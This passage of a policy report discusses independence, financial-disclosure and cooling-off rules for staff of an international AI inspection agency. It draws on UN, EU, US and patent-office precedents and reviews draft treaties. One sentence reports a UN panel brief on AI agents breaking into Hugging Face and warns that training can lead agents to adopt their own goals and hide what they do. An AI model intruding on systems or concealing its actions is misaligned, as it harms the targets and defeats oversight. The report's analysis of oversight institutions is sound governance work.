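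The AI Evaluator Forum went beyond AEF-1 on this point in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The more than 100 signatories asked that no frontier AI company, including a rival of the one being evaluated, own or govern such an evaluator. They also asked evaluators to mitigate conflicts as well as disclose them, to have no other significant business with these companies, and to refuse any reward that depends on their findings. A minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire might still satisfy these conditions.

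His broadest complaint was about donors. He said that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up or support evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asked how people would react if a charity tied to investors in BP and Shell paid for the environmental inspectors. AEF-1's ban on control by the company does not cover a donor who merely owns shares in it.

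Bak-Coleman expected defenders to reply that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs. He answered that the structure matters more than any individual's intentions, because the public has to trust the evaluators. This is a fair point about appearances, but whether someone still owns the shares is also important. A donor who has irrevocably given away his shares no longer gets richer when the price rises, although his charity has more to spend. A donor who still owns them, and decides each year whether to renew an evaluator's grant, has both a motive and a means to influence the evaluator's findings.

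Evaluators have taken opposite approaches to money from the companies they evaluate. Apollo Research asks these companies to pay a fair market price and accepts no grants or investments from them. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates and is funded mainly by donations. It names many of its supporters, including Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, so outsiders can look into what they own. METR bans donations from employees of the leading AI companies, but the ban as worded does not cover the companies' investors.

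An international agency could avoid most conflicts involving donors with AI shares by funding itself through compulsory contributions, but it would still hire people whose earlier research depended on such donors. These recruits should declare every grant from the past four years, the period PNAS uses, and whether they hope for another. If a grant has ended, declaring it is enough. If a donor has promised to support a recruit's next project, the agency should treat the promise like a job offer.

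### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity for three years. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025, resolution 79/325) requires every candidate to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest in the nomination, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join.

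The resolution does not name anyone to check the disclosures, and it doesn't require members to step aside or sell anything. It allows at most two members with the same affiliation, which prevents one company from dominating the panel, but twenty companies could still fill all 40 seats. Private companies may help pay for the panel's work, as long as their contributions are public.

In June 2026, four of the 40 members of the UN's AI panel had their main jobs at big American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalled that governments broadly agreed on protecting the panel from the technology industry but adopted a vague resolution because they could not agree on detailed principles. By contrast, the UN-backed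 panels on climate change and biodiversity each have a meeting of all their member states set the conflict-of-interest rules. That gives the rules more authority, but it also gives governments more power over the scientists.

Governments can object to a member for reasons unrelated to money. Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2. It supported the panel but raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Selling shares would not have resolved an objection to the expert's ties with a government. An agency would have to check whether the person still had a state job, a state salary or a post to return to.

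On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The panel blamed a neglect of basic cybersecurity and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Four days later Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, these companies were OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

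An acknowledgement like this does not mean that anyone broke a rule or that the brief was wrong. Under the resolution, members can have conflicts of interest and are asked only to declare them. The brief also criticized OpenAI strongly, which does not suggest that donors had influenced it in the company's favor, although a rival's investors might have welcomed the criticism. A salary from a technology company is a more direct tie than a link to a donor with AI shares, so the four members with industry jobs deserve at least as much scrutiny.

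Disclosure and a mixed membership may be enough when a panel summarises published research, since other scientists can read the same papers. Assessing one company's failure is closer to an inspection. Any member who drew a salary from or held shares in OpenAI or one of its rivals should have been recused from that assessment, and the resolution would have been stronger if it had required this.

### Who checks the declarations?

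The UN Secretariat's staff regulations require officials at director level and above to file financial statements covering themselves, their spouses and their dependent children. Staff who handle purchasing or invest the UN's money must also file. The UN Ethics Office runs the programme and has an outside firm review the statements. The statements are confidential, but the most senior officials can choose to publish a summary.

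An AI agency should require financial disclosures from everyone involved in an assessment, rather than deciding by rank who must file. A junior tester who chooses the questions for a model can influence the result more than the director of personnel can. Staff should file before they start and once a year afterwards, and should report any change, such as an inheritance or a spouse's new job, within days.

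The reviewers also need outside records to compare the statements with, because a tester's own statement won't reveal shares she left out. The agency could require recruits to let their banks and former employers confirm what they own. AI companies keep records of the shares they give employees, so a former employee could hardly hide them. The reviewers could then check a random sample of the other staff each year.

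The UN Joint Inspection Unit's 2017 review of conflicts of interest in the UN system covered organisations as well as individuals. It recommended that the heads of UN bodies have their ethics officers record the situations that most often create conflicts for the organisation itself. For an AI agency, these might include a large gift from one member state or free use of models from a company that the agency tests, neither of which would show up in a staff member's personal declaration.

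The head of the UN Ethics Office reports to the Secretary-General, which would be an awkward arrangement for an inspectorate. Suppose the head of an AI agency has spent a year persuading a famous researcher to become chief scientist, but she refuses to sell $5 million in shares, and the ethics officer says the researcher cannot take the job. If the agency's head decides whether to renew the officer's contract, the officer has a reason to accept a weak compromise, such as recusing the researcher from work on a single company. The problem is worse when the officer has to review the head's own financial declaration.

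The Joint Inspection Unit has long recommended that ethics chiefs in UN bodies have limited terms and direct access to the governing body. An AI agency could appoint its ethics officer for one long, non-renewable term and let only the governing board dismiss the officer, with a duty to publish its reasons. Board members should not see staff's declarations of interests. Some members would represent governments with AI companies to protect, and a list of inspectors' debts, investments and family ties would greatly help an intelligence service find someone to pressure.

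California has given a state agency part of the job of checking that evaluators are independent. Under a law passed in September 2026, organisations can ask the agency to designate them as independent verifiers of AI, but they must first demonstrate their independence, according to Kalkar and colleagues. AI companies do not have to use these verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues describe a designation body that would also check whether evaluators continue to qualify. Member states could create a similar small body for an international agency, with auditors and former judges who review the declarations of the agency's head and most senior staff.

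The ethics officer could publish with every report whether each person who worked on it met the rules, who stepped aside, and what exceptions the agency allowed. Outsiders need to know this, but they don't need to see anyone's bank balance. Once a year, the officer could also publish how many declarations she had checked against outside records, how many were wrong, and how often the head of the agency had rejected her advice.

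## Do limits on later employment and length of service prevent capture?

An inspector who has sold her shares and is not discussing a job with anyone may still expect an AI company to hire her one day. Agencies have tried two kinds of limit to address this. A cooling-off period restricts what she may do after she leaves, and a limit on length of service makes her leave before she grows too close to the people she oversees. The two conflict because limits on service make more people look for new jobs, including the industry jobs that cooling-off periods restrict.

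### What existing rules forbid

The UN Secretariat's main cooling-off rule covers only staff who help buy goods and services. Kofi Annan issued it in December 2006 after a series of procurement scandals. His spokesman called it "unprecedented" for the Secretariat, according to UN News' *Annan puts in place 'unprecedented' employment restrictions for UN procurement staff*. The table takes its terms from the United Nations' *Post-employment restrictions* (2006), the European Union's Staff Regulations for its officials (2025), and the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*.

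| | UN procurement staff | EU officials | US federal staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on jobs | One year, for suppliers they dealt with in their last three years | For two years they must report any planned job, and the institution may forbid it if it relates to their last three years' work and could conflict with the institution's interests | None in general |
| Limits on contacts | Two years, on procurement matters they were responsible for in their last three years | 12 months for senior officials, on lobbying about matters from their last three years | Permanent for specific cases they worked on; two years for cases under their responsibility in their last year; one year for senior staff, on any matter before their old agency |
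| Penalty | A note on file advising against rehiring; the supplier may lose its UN registration | Disciplinary action | Up to one year in prison, or five if wilful; a civil penalty of up to $50,000 or the pay received, whichever is greater |

Suppose a tester leaves an AI agency and immediately joins a company whose model she has just assessed. The UN rule would not apply to her, because she did no purchasing for the agency. The American rules would let her take the job and advise the company on how to pass the agency's next test, as long as she did not contact the agency on the company's behalf. Those rules address the smaller risk, because an AI agency has more to fear from what she tells the company than from what she says to her old office.

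The EU's rule would suit this case best, because the institution could forbid the job or attach conditions to it. The rule also applies by analogy to temporary and contract staff, according to the European Economic and Social Committee (2025). But the institution has only 30 working days to decide, and the job counts as approved if it doesn't reply in time. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Epic fail of EU institutions in implementation of conflict of interest rules* (2020) criticized a "staggeringly low rejection rate" and described three officials who went straight into lobbying or public policy jobs. The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the rate could be low partly because most planned jobs are harmless. Still, if a rule depends on managers refusing requests from departing colleagues, someone else needs to check their decisions.

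Penalties are a bigger problem for an international agency. It cannot imprison anyone, and a note in a personnel file will not deter someone who does not plan to return. In a draft of its 2013 staff reform, the European Union (2013) wrote that former officials who break their duties should face disciplinary action, but that means little to a 35-year-old with a new job and no pension to lose yet. The UN's threat against suppliers works because they want the UN's business, whereas an AI company would welcome being barred from inspections. The agency could instead repeat any assessment the tester had worked on, with a new team and at the company's expense, and make the company wait for the result before releasing its model.

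Members would also need to write the rule into national law. California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a ban written only into the tester's contract might not be enforceable there.

### Do officials go easy on future employers?

Economists make two opposing predictions about an official who hopes for a job in industry. She may go easy on companies that could hire her, behavior that economists call capture or rent seeking. Or she may work harder, because companies want people who have shown that they know the rules and can use them.

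The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms, mostly law firms, that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications within each specialised unit more or less at random, so examiners had little chance to pick easy cases from firms they liked. Those who left had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

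A firm might hire examiners who already agreed with it, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that an examiner might have hoped to join but did not. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for firms in the same postal district as the eventual employer. Examiners who left often went to work near their old universities, and they had also favoured firms in those areas, while examiners who stayed at the patent office had not. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. It also lowered the quality of the patents granted. Those that went to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations, a common measure of quality.

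Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About a third left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts S.E.C*. Those who joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues, as their cases brought 15.9 per cent higher damages and were 4.2 per cent more likely to lead to criminal prosecution, according to IR Magazine's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties, study shows*.

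The same study found some evidence that SEC lawyers eased off in their last year, and other research has found similar timing. *A Regulator's Career Option* (Charles-Cadogan, 2026) cites work on the American communications regulator, where commissioners who later took industry jobs increased their support for industry by nearly 11 per cent in their last year. It also cites a 2024 study by Katic and Kim, which found that companies got better treatment from regulators mainly just before one of those regulators joined them.

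Credit analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, sometimes go to work for a company they have rated. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in 2016 that these analysts had given their future employers higher ratings, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Tabakovic and Wollmann, who summarise this work, add that Elisabeth Kempf found about the same bias among analysts of riskier corporate debt, but that the analysts she studied were more accurate overall.

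A 2014 study by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators. According to *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), more of them moved between government and the private sector when enforcement was intense. This fits poorly with the idea that banks reward leniency, which would lead to more job offers when enforcement was slack. But a pattern across whole periods cannot show how an individual regulator treated a particular bank.

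These results conflict less than they seem to, because Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated different firms, whereas deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. An official can be tough in general and still be lenient toward one firm, as Kempf's analysts apparently were. An agency that checks only whether its testers are strict on average would therefore miss this leniency. It should compare each tester's results company by company, and review her final year of work again after she has taken a new job.

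### Does a cooling-off period make officials stricter?

The American one-year limit gives unusually direct evidence because it applies to most senior officials only if they earn above a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz and colleagues examined payroll records for 22 million federal employees and found that, in 33 agencies, more employees than expected earned just below the threshold. These employees had performed better than comparable colleagues, yet they took fewer promotions and smaller raises as they neared the threshold. At the SEC, which was exempt until 2014, the clustering appeared only after the exemption ended.

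Using a statistical model, the study estimates that 49 per cent of the regulators in these agencies respond to the prospect of an outside job, giving up about $6,400 a year on average. Only 4.3 per cent of employees there were ever paid just under the threshold, within $5,000 of it, presumably because most never earn that much. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also kept their pay below the threshold that triggers a similar ban under a 2007 law.

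The limit also changed how people did their jobs. When the SEC's exemption ended, lawyers above the threshold had worse prospects outside government, and they stepped up their enforcement. This supports the case for cooling-off periods, though it also suggests that some of these lawyers had been holding back.

The overall effect was small, however. In the study's model of the federal government, a second year of restrictions would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Abolishing the restrictions would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effect is small partly because people can avoid the restrictions by keeping their pay down, so an AI agency should apply its rule to everyone who tests, inspects or approves reports, whatever they earn. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think that better internal governance of regulators might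 achieve more than longer bans.

Joseph Kalmenovitz also co-wrote a study, with Duchin and Wang, that seems to contradict this one. They found that regulators who move between government and industry issue more enforcement actions and apply rules more strictly than those who don't. The two studies compare different people, since someone can change sectors without having kept her salary low so that she could lobby later. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that the reported effects also vary by agency.

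### Would AI testers behave the same way?

None of these studies covered AI, and there are reasons to expect both more and less bias there. A patent examiner with about two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a former examiner could expect $100,000 or more outside the patent office, or up to $160,000 with a law degree. The pay gap for an AI tester would be much wider. She would also have far fewer possible employers, so each would matter more to her.

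On the other hand, junior patent examiners decide cases almost alone, and their supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. A team of testers running a published set of tests has less room to do favours. AI companies also need people who can find dangerous faults before a release, so a tester might impress them by finding one. This would work best for faults the company can fix quietly, because it would be less keen to hire a tester whose report stopped a release, even though she had shown the same skill.

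Suppose the agency's testers normally cleared 60 out of every 100 models. If the patent results carried over in full, the testers would clear 68 to 71 out of every 100 models from companies that later hired them.

Pay in shares may add a different bias. Charles-Cadogan treats a regulator's possible move as an option, worth

> max(αV − K, 0)

where V is the company's value, α is the fraction of it that she would receive as pay, and K is what she earns now. If the job would pay less than K, she stays where she is and loses nothing.

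Suppose an agency official earns $200,000 and could instead join a company worth $500 billion, where she would receive a millionth of its value, or $500,000. Moving is worth $300,000 to her. Before she leaves, she can approve a gamble that is equally likely to double the company's value or wipe it out. Moving would then be worth $800,000 if the gamble succeeds and nothing if it fails, since she could stay at the agency. That averages $400,000, so she gains $100,000 from a gamble that leaves shareholders no better off on average and could hurt everyone else.

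Charles-Cadogan built his model for banks and illustrates it with figures he chose, so it does not show that regulators think this way. But it identifies a danger that studies of patents could not detect. A tester might enforce every minor rule and still be too willing to let a company take a large risk.

### What a year's wait costs

A ban on taking the job itself costs the leaver:

> (outside pay − agency allowance) × length of the ban

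In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead its work on severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. The post is senior, but a leading tester at the agency might want a job like this. The table shows how much pay she would lose by waiting to take it, leaving out the shares and assuming the agency had paid her $200,000 a year.

| Length of ban | No allowance | Half her agency salary | Full agency salary |
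|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $277,500 | $227,500 | $177,500 |
| One year | $555,000 | $455,000 | $355,000 |
| Two years | $1,110,000 | $910,000 | $710,000 |

These figures assume that she earns nothing else. If a university paid her $150,000 while she waited a year without an allowance, her loss would fall from $555,000 to $405,000.

How much this deters recruits depends on how long they plan to stay. If staff receive full agency pay during a one-year job ban, the $355,000 loss is about $51,000 for each year of a seven-year term, $71,000 for each year of a five-year term, and $177,500 for each year of a two-year term. A two-year recruit would in effect earn $22,500 a year, which few people with other offers would accept. An agency that combined short contracts with a long job ban would therefore mostly attract people whom no AI company wanted, or who were sure they would never want to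 work for one.

The small effects on recruitment in the American model therefore offer little reassurance, because the rule there lets people take the job straight away and restricts only whom they may contact. Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence of leniency, but they caution that their results don't by themselves justify cooling-off periods, which could keep talented people away. They add that the prospect of a better job may also make examiners work harder. Research published by the Cato Institute on American state politicians suggests that cooling-off laws may also encourage people already in office to stay longer.

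Allowances are expensive for the agency too. If it had 50 testers on five-year terms, about ten would leave each year, and paying all ten for another year would cost $2 million, a fifth of its spending on testers' salaries. The agency could reduce this cost by ending the allowance when a former tester takes a permitted job.

A narrower ban, covering only the companies a tester has assessed, would burden everyone less, but it would let her take those companies' secrets to a rival. If she had assessed two of six companies in her last two years, she could join any of the other four at once. A company she had assessed would learn nothing new from her about its own models, though it could learn about the agency's tests. The ban should therefore cover rivals as well, which makes it nearly as broad as a ban on the whole industry.

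The European Ombudsman regards the right to work as fundamental and accepts limits on it only if they are necessary and proportionate. A one-year ban with full pay, for people who have recently seen companies' confidential files, could probably meet that test, but a two-year unpaid ban for every employee could not. The agency can also shorten the ban for someone whose knowledge is out of date, for example because the companies have released the models she saw and the agency has replaced the tests she knew.

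### Fixed terms and the last year

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) limits most of its professional staff to seven years of service. The IAEA also rotates many of its professionals through fixed terms instead of offering them careers. These policies keep knowledge current, share posts among more countries, and prevent anyone from running a department for decades. But even an honest inspector who has done the job well has to look for another one. The European Ombudsman noted a milder form of this at the European Commission, where a shift to contract staff has made the workforce more mobile.

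If officials do ease off in their last year, shorter terms put more of an agency's work at risk. When everyone serves seven years, about 14 per cent of the staff are in their last year at any time. With five-year terms the share is 20 per cent, and with two-year terms it is half.

Short terms also leave less time for bias towards past employers to fade. *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, from the McCombs School of Business, found that regulators' favouritism towards a former employer declines over time. Suppose, for simplicity, that this favouritism lasts for the first year of a term and that the prospect of the next job influences the final year. Someone on a seven-year term would have five years free of both, while someone on a two-year term would have none.

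An agency could deal with the last year directly by taking people off company assessments for their final six months. They could train their successors or write new tests for models that anyone can download. This would take up 7 per cent of a seven-year term, compared with 25 per cent of a two-year term. It would cost much less than an allowance, because the tester would still be doing useful work. Her knowledge of companies' secrets would also be six months older when she left, so the ban afterwards could be shorter. People who resign early would have to give notice and move to other work the same day.

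A single non-renewable term of about seven years is probably best for testers, because it would remove the pressure that renewals create. The agency would still need some permanent staff, especially to handle tips and run its computer security, where experience matters more than recent work on models. The risk with permanent staff is that they grow used to the same companies and stop asking awkward questions.

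### Resident inspectors and evaluators inside companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how familiar inspectors become with a plant without ending their employment. It stations inspectors full-time at nuclear plants and has long limited each of them to seven years at one site. They then move to another plant or another job at the commission, so the people at the first plant have no say in their future. Inspectors who leave the government are subject to federal limits on later employment, which the commission sets out in a chart for its staff.

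Bak-Coleman wrote that the 2026 proposals for "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies borrow "not so discreetly" from this system. Like the nuclear inspectors, the evaluators would be on site every day, so they would learn which engineer to ask and notice when a routine changes, which a visiting team may not do. But the proposals would not give the evaluators the same kind of employer as the inspectors.

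| | Resident nuclear inspector | Embedded AI evaluator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Government regulator | Private evaluator or consultancy |
| Chosen by | The regulator | The AI company |
| Right to be there | Law | The company's agreement |
| Longest stay | Seven years at one site | Depends on the agreement |
| Likely next job | Another post with the regulator | Another evaluator or an AI company, possibly the same one |

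An evaluator embedded in an AI company works every day beside people who may later offer her a job, and her current employer may depend on that company for its next contract. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the consultancy Accenture to set up a full evaluation practice. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they assess, because the advice can be worth more than the evaluation. They want a separate body to collect compulsory fees from AI companies and to choose, assign and pay the evaluators. Such a body could also rotate evaluators among companies, whereas a company that picks its own evaluators has no reason to rotate them.

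Rotation would be harder in AI than in nuclear power because AI has few leading companies and they guard their methods from each other. An evaluator who spent a year at each of six companies would know more of the industry's secrets than anyone who works in it, and any of the six would pay a great deal to hire her.

An international agency could place two staff members at each company for a year at a time, replacing one every six months so that someone always knows the site. Between placements, each would spend at least a year at headquarters without access to any company's files. Over a seven-year term, a staff member would see three or four companies, and what she knew about the first would be several years old when she left the agency. The host company should have no part in appraising her and should not be able to offer her a job while she is placed there.

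### Jobs in the security services

Most cooling-off rules do not cover a former inspector who joins an intelligence agency. The UN's rule covers only suppliers. The American limits apply to contacts on behalf of anyone "except the United States", so a former official who joins the National Security Agency can call her old office the next day. The EU's duty to report covers any occupation, paid or unpaid, so it would include a job with a national security service. But its ban for senior officials covers only lobbying, and an intelligence service would hire an inspector for other work.

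Moves between bodies of a single government are unremarkable, like Adam Beaumont's return to GCHQ from the British institute. But for a year after leaving, senior American officials may not represent a foreign government before American officials or help it influence those officials' decisions. An international agency has no government of its own, so it needs a similar rule covering work for any government, including the inspector's own.

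The ban could not cover all government work, because in many countries most inspectors would come from ministries or state laboratories and would have no other employer to return to. It should cover intelligence services, military units that plan attacks or cyber operations, and offices that promote the country's AI companies. It could last two years for anyone who has inspected sites in another country, since knowledge of a data centre's layout stays useful for longer than knowledge of a model's details. Each member state would have to promise not to hire former staff into these jobs during the ban, and the agency should pay those staff an allowance on the same terms as those waiting to join a company.

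A security service could easily evade a promise not to hire former inspectors. It can hire one secretly or give her a job title at an ordinary ministry. It may not even need to hire her if it can question her informally. Members should therefore also promise not to question former inspectors, and the agency should keep a confidential contact to whom they can report any approach for years after they leave. Fewer will report an approach from their own country than from a foreign service, so the agency also has to limit what each inspector learns while she works there.

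Governments can also use rules on later employment to hinder the agency. If an American government tester joined it, federal law would forbid her to talk to American officials on its behalf about a specific company's case that she had handled in her old job, unless an exception applied. The exception for international organisations requires the United States to take part in the organisation and the Secretary of State to certify in advance that the contact is in America's interests. A separate exception for scientific information also depends on the government's approval. The agency should give such conversations to someone else, so that no government can decide which inspectors may speak for the agency.

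## What do published plans for an AI agency say about its staff?

Two 2023 plans for an AI agency, a draft treaty and a research paper, hardly mention which staff rules belong in the agency's founding treaty. Planners have to decide this because some of the promises that protect staff can come only from governments. For example, a staff regulation can forbid a former inspector to answer a security service's questions, but only a government can promise that its service won't ask them. Since 2023, states have founded one new treaty body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), but it has no power to inspect.

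### A draft treaty that leaves the agency for later

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty that would ban AI systems that take more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to develop and require states to regulate those that take between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would not create an agency, but states would promise to negotiate in good faith about one, which would verify compliance, research how to control very powerful AI and adjust the two limits.

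Miotti's draft has no clause on the agency's staff. One of its models, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, has none either, because it relies on the IAEA's inspectors. But another model, the Chemical Weapons Convention, set up its own inspectorate and bans the staff from taking outside instructions.

The gap would matter most before the agency existed. Miotti's draft would require states to tell international authorities the location and size of their large clusters of advanced chips. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, and nothing in the draft delays the reports until the agency exists. An official would therefore receive a list of the most important data centres in each member state, and the treaty would not require that official to keep it secret or to be independent of any government. One more sentence in the treaty could fix this by delaying the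 reports until the agency has staff rules in force.

The draft also provides for talks about visits by "independent evaluators" but does not define "independent". One state could accept an evaluator who owns shares in the company under investigation, while another could refuse anyone who has ever worked in the industry.

Miotti's plan includes protection for whistleblowers, defined as people who report unlawful or dangerous AI development. An inspector who reported a secret training run would qualify, but one who reported that her old ministry had asked her to skip inspecting a building might not, because the request is pressure on an inspector rather than AI development. The definition should also cover people who report such pressure.

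A harder problem is that the agency would both do AI research and control the ban. It could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that "they are able to safely build and deploy" AI at least as capable as humans. If "they" means the agency, its researchers would be judging their own work. Someone who has spent years on a system has a strong reason to find it safe, even if she owns no shares and wants no other job. The treaty would need to give the decision to people who had not worked on the research.

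### Four institutions and one idea about staff

Ho and colleagues compared four possible institutions, only one of which might inspect data centres. They did not discuss its inspectors' independence. They expected some states to fear that inspections would reveal secrets to their adversaries, and suggested information security and automated monitoring as partial solutions. Automated monitoring would let fewer people see the secrets, but someone would still have to install the equipment and read the results, as with UNSCOM's automated cameras.

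Ho and colleagues also wanted a second institution, a scientific commission, with a "clear buffer" between its experts and the policymakers who act for their states. They warned that political interests could sway the commission if governments nominated its experts, as they do for the UN-backed climate panel, because AI had no discipline as robust as climate science to resist them. The paper proposed no buffer against AI companies, although it wanted experts who work at the cutting edge of the technology, many of whom have jobs at those companies.

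The paper's one suggestion about employment is for a third institution, an international laboratory for AI safety research modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Because the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them, those who stay at the companies could have "dual appointments or advisory roles". That is reasonable for research that other scientists can check, but it would be a bad arrangement for an inspector, who would still have a salary, shares and a manager at a company she might have to inspect.

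Dual appointments could spread if one body took on several functions. Ho and colleagues called the commission and the laboratory an obvious pairing. In a combined body, a researcher on an AI company's payroll could help write the official assessment of how dangerous that company's models are. The rules should depend on what a person does, and researchers with dual appointments should give up the second job before they move to judging companies.

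The same paper's discussion of access contains a better idea for inspectorates, which is to give each person only the access their task requires. Researchers who design tests can often work by sending questions to a model and reading its answers, without being able to copy it. Those who study a model's internal workings need the model itself, but may not need the newest one. An agency that limited access this way would depend less on everyone keeping their oath.

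### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global (2026), although the UN Secretary-General attended the Shanghai ceremony.

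The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). That made China the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance when the account was written. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, discusses the WAICO agreement's articles on purposes, voting, money and withdrawal. Neither account describes any staff rules, but the agreement may still contain some.

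WAICO's staff will need some conflict-of-interest rules even though they won't inspect anyone, because one of WAICO's functions is to match supply and demand for AI among its members. An official who introduces a health ministry to a supplier could be very valuable to that supplier. UN procurement staff were in a similar position, and in 2006 Kofi Annan restricted the jobs they could take after leaving.

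Companies may also give WAICO money. Magliveras reports that the Council must approve each contribution and that no contribution may distort the organisation's purposes or functions. If a company pays for a training programme, and the officials who run it also advise governments on which systems to buy, they may favour the company without anyone asking them to. An AI inspectorate should not copy this arrangement, because the Council's approval does not stop staff from knowing who pays for their work.

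The table compares the three texts. "Not described" means that neither Magliveras nor SESEC covers the point.

| Rule | Miotti | Ho and colleagues | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on instructions | Silent | Silent, apart from the commission's "clear buffer" | Not described |
| Member undertaking | Silent | Silent | Not described |
| Secondment | Silent | Silent, apart from dual appointments at the research laboratory | Not described |
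| Financial interests | Silent | Silent | Not described |
| Later employment | Silent | Silent | Not described |
| Enforcement | Silent | Silent | Not described |

The two 2023 plans require less of an agency's staff than the UN requires of the members of its scientific panel on AI, who must at least disclose conflicts of interest. But Ho and colleagues were comparing kinds of institution, not drafting a statute, and Miotti left the agency to later talks, so it would be unfair to read either plan as a decision that staff need no rules.

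### When is silence a fault?

Founding treaties often leave staff matters to regulations that the organisation adopts later, as the IAEA Statute does with the oath.

This division of labour suits AI particularly well because the details change so fast. A treaty that listed the companies whose shares staff may not own would probably be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Governments normally have to ratify any change to a treaty, whereas a governing board can change a regulation at its next meeting.

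A treaty can still include a short rule about financial interests. The International Coffee Agreement of 2007 bars the coffee organisation's executive director and staff from having any financial interest in the coffee industry, trade or transport. The rule doesn't name specific companies, so it doesn't need rewriting when one is founded or goes bankrupt. An AI treaty could include a similar rule and leave the regulations to define the industry. The AI industry would be harder to define than the coffee industry, because so many ordinary companies now build or sell AI.

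A plan is flawed if it omits a rule that would bind someone other than the staff, because staff regulations cannot impose such a rule. That is why the UN Charter and Article VII of the IAEA Statute both include a promise by member states not to seek to influence the staff.

Leaving staff rules out of a plan is also a fault when staff start work before anyone has written the regulations. UNSCOM began inspecting about two months after its creation, with people on loan from governments. An AI agency set up in a crisis would face the same pressure to borrow people first and write the rules afterwards. Its treaty could bar anyone from entering a data centre or opening a company's files until the staff regulations are in force.

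### Which rules need treaty force

A rule needs treaty force if it must bind states, or bind companies through those states' laws. The table sorts the main rules for an AI agency by whether they need treaty force.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Oath, recusal, financial statements, list of banned shares | Staff | Staff regulations |
| No pressure on staff, and no punishment at home afterwards | Governments | Treaty |
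| Immunity for official acts, including in the inspector's own country | Governments | Treaty, with no reservations allowed |
| No attempts by companies to influence staff | Companies | National law, which the treaty requires |
| Wait before taking a job with an AI company | Staff and companies | Regulations for the length and allowance; national law to make the ban enforceable |
| No hiring or questioning of former inspectors by intelligence services | Governments | Treaty |
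| Grounds for dismissing the agency's head | Member states acting together | Treaty |

The last rule needs treaty force for a different reason. As an ordinary regulation, it would be weak protection against a majority like the one that dismissed José Bustani from the OPCW, which could rewrite it first. The same applies to an ethics officer whom only the governing board can dismiss.

Under WAICO's voting rule, such a majority can be slightly less than half the membership. Two-thirds of the Council's members must be present, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 14 votes are enough if 20 members are present and voting. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) If an AI agency had the same voting rule and kept its ban on outside instructions only in regulations, 14 of its 29 member governments could repeal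 the ban.

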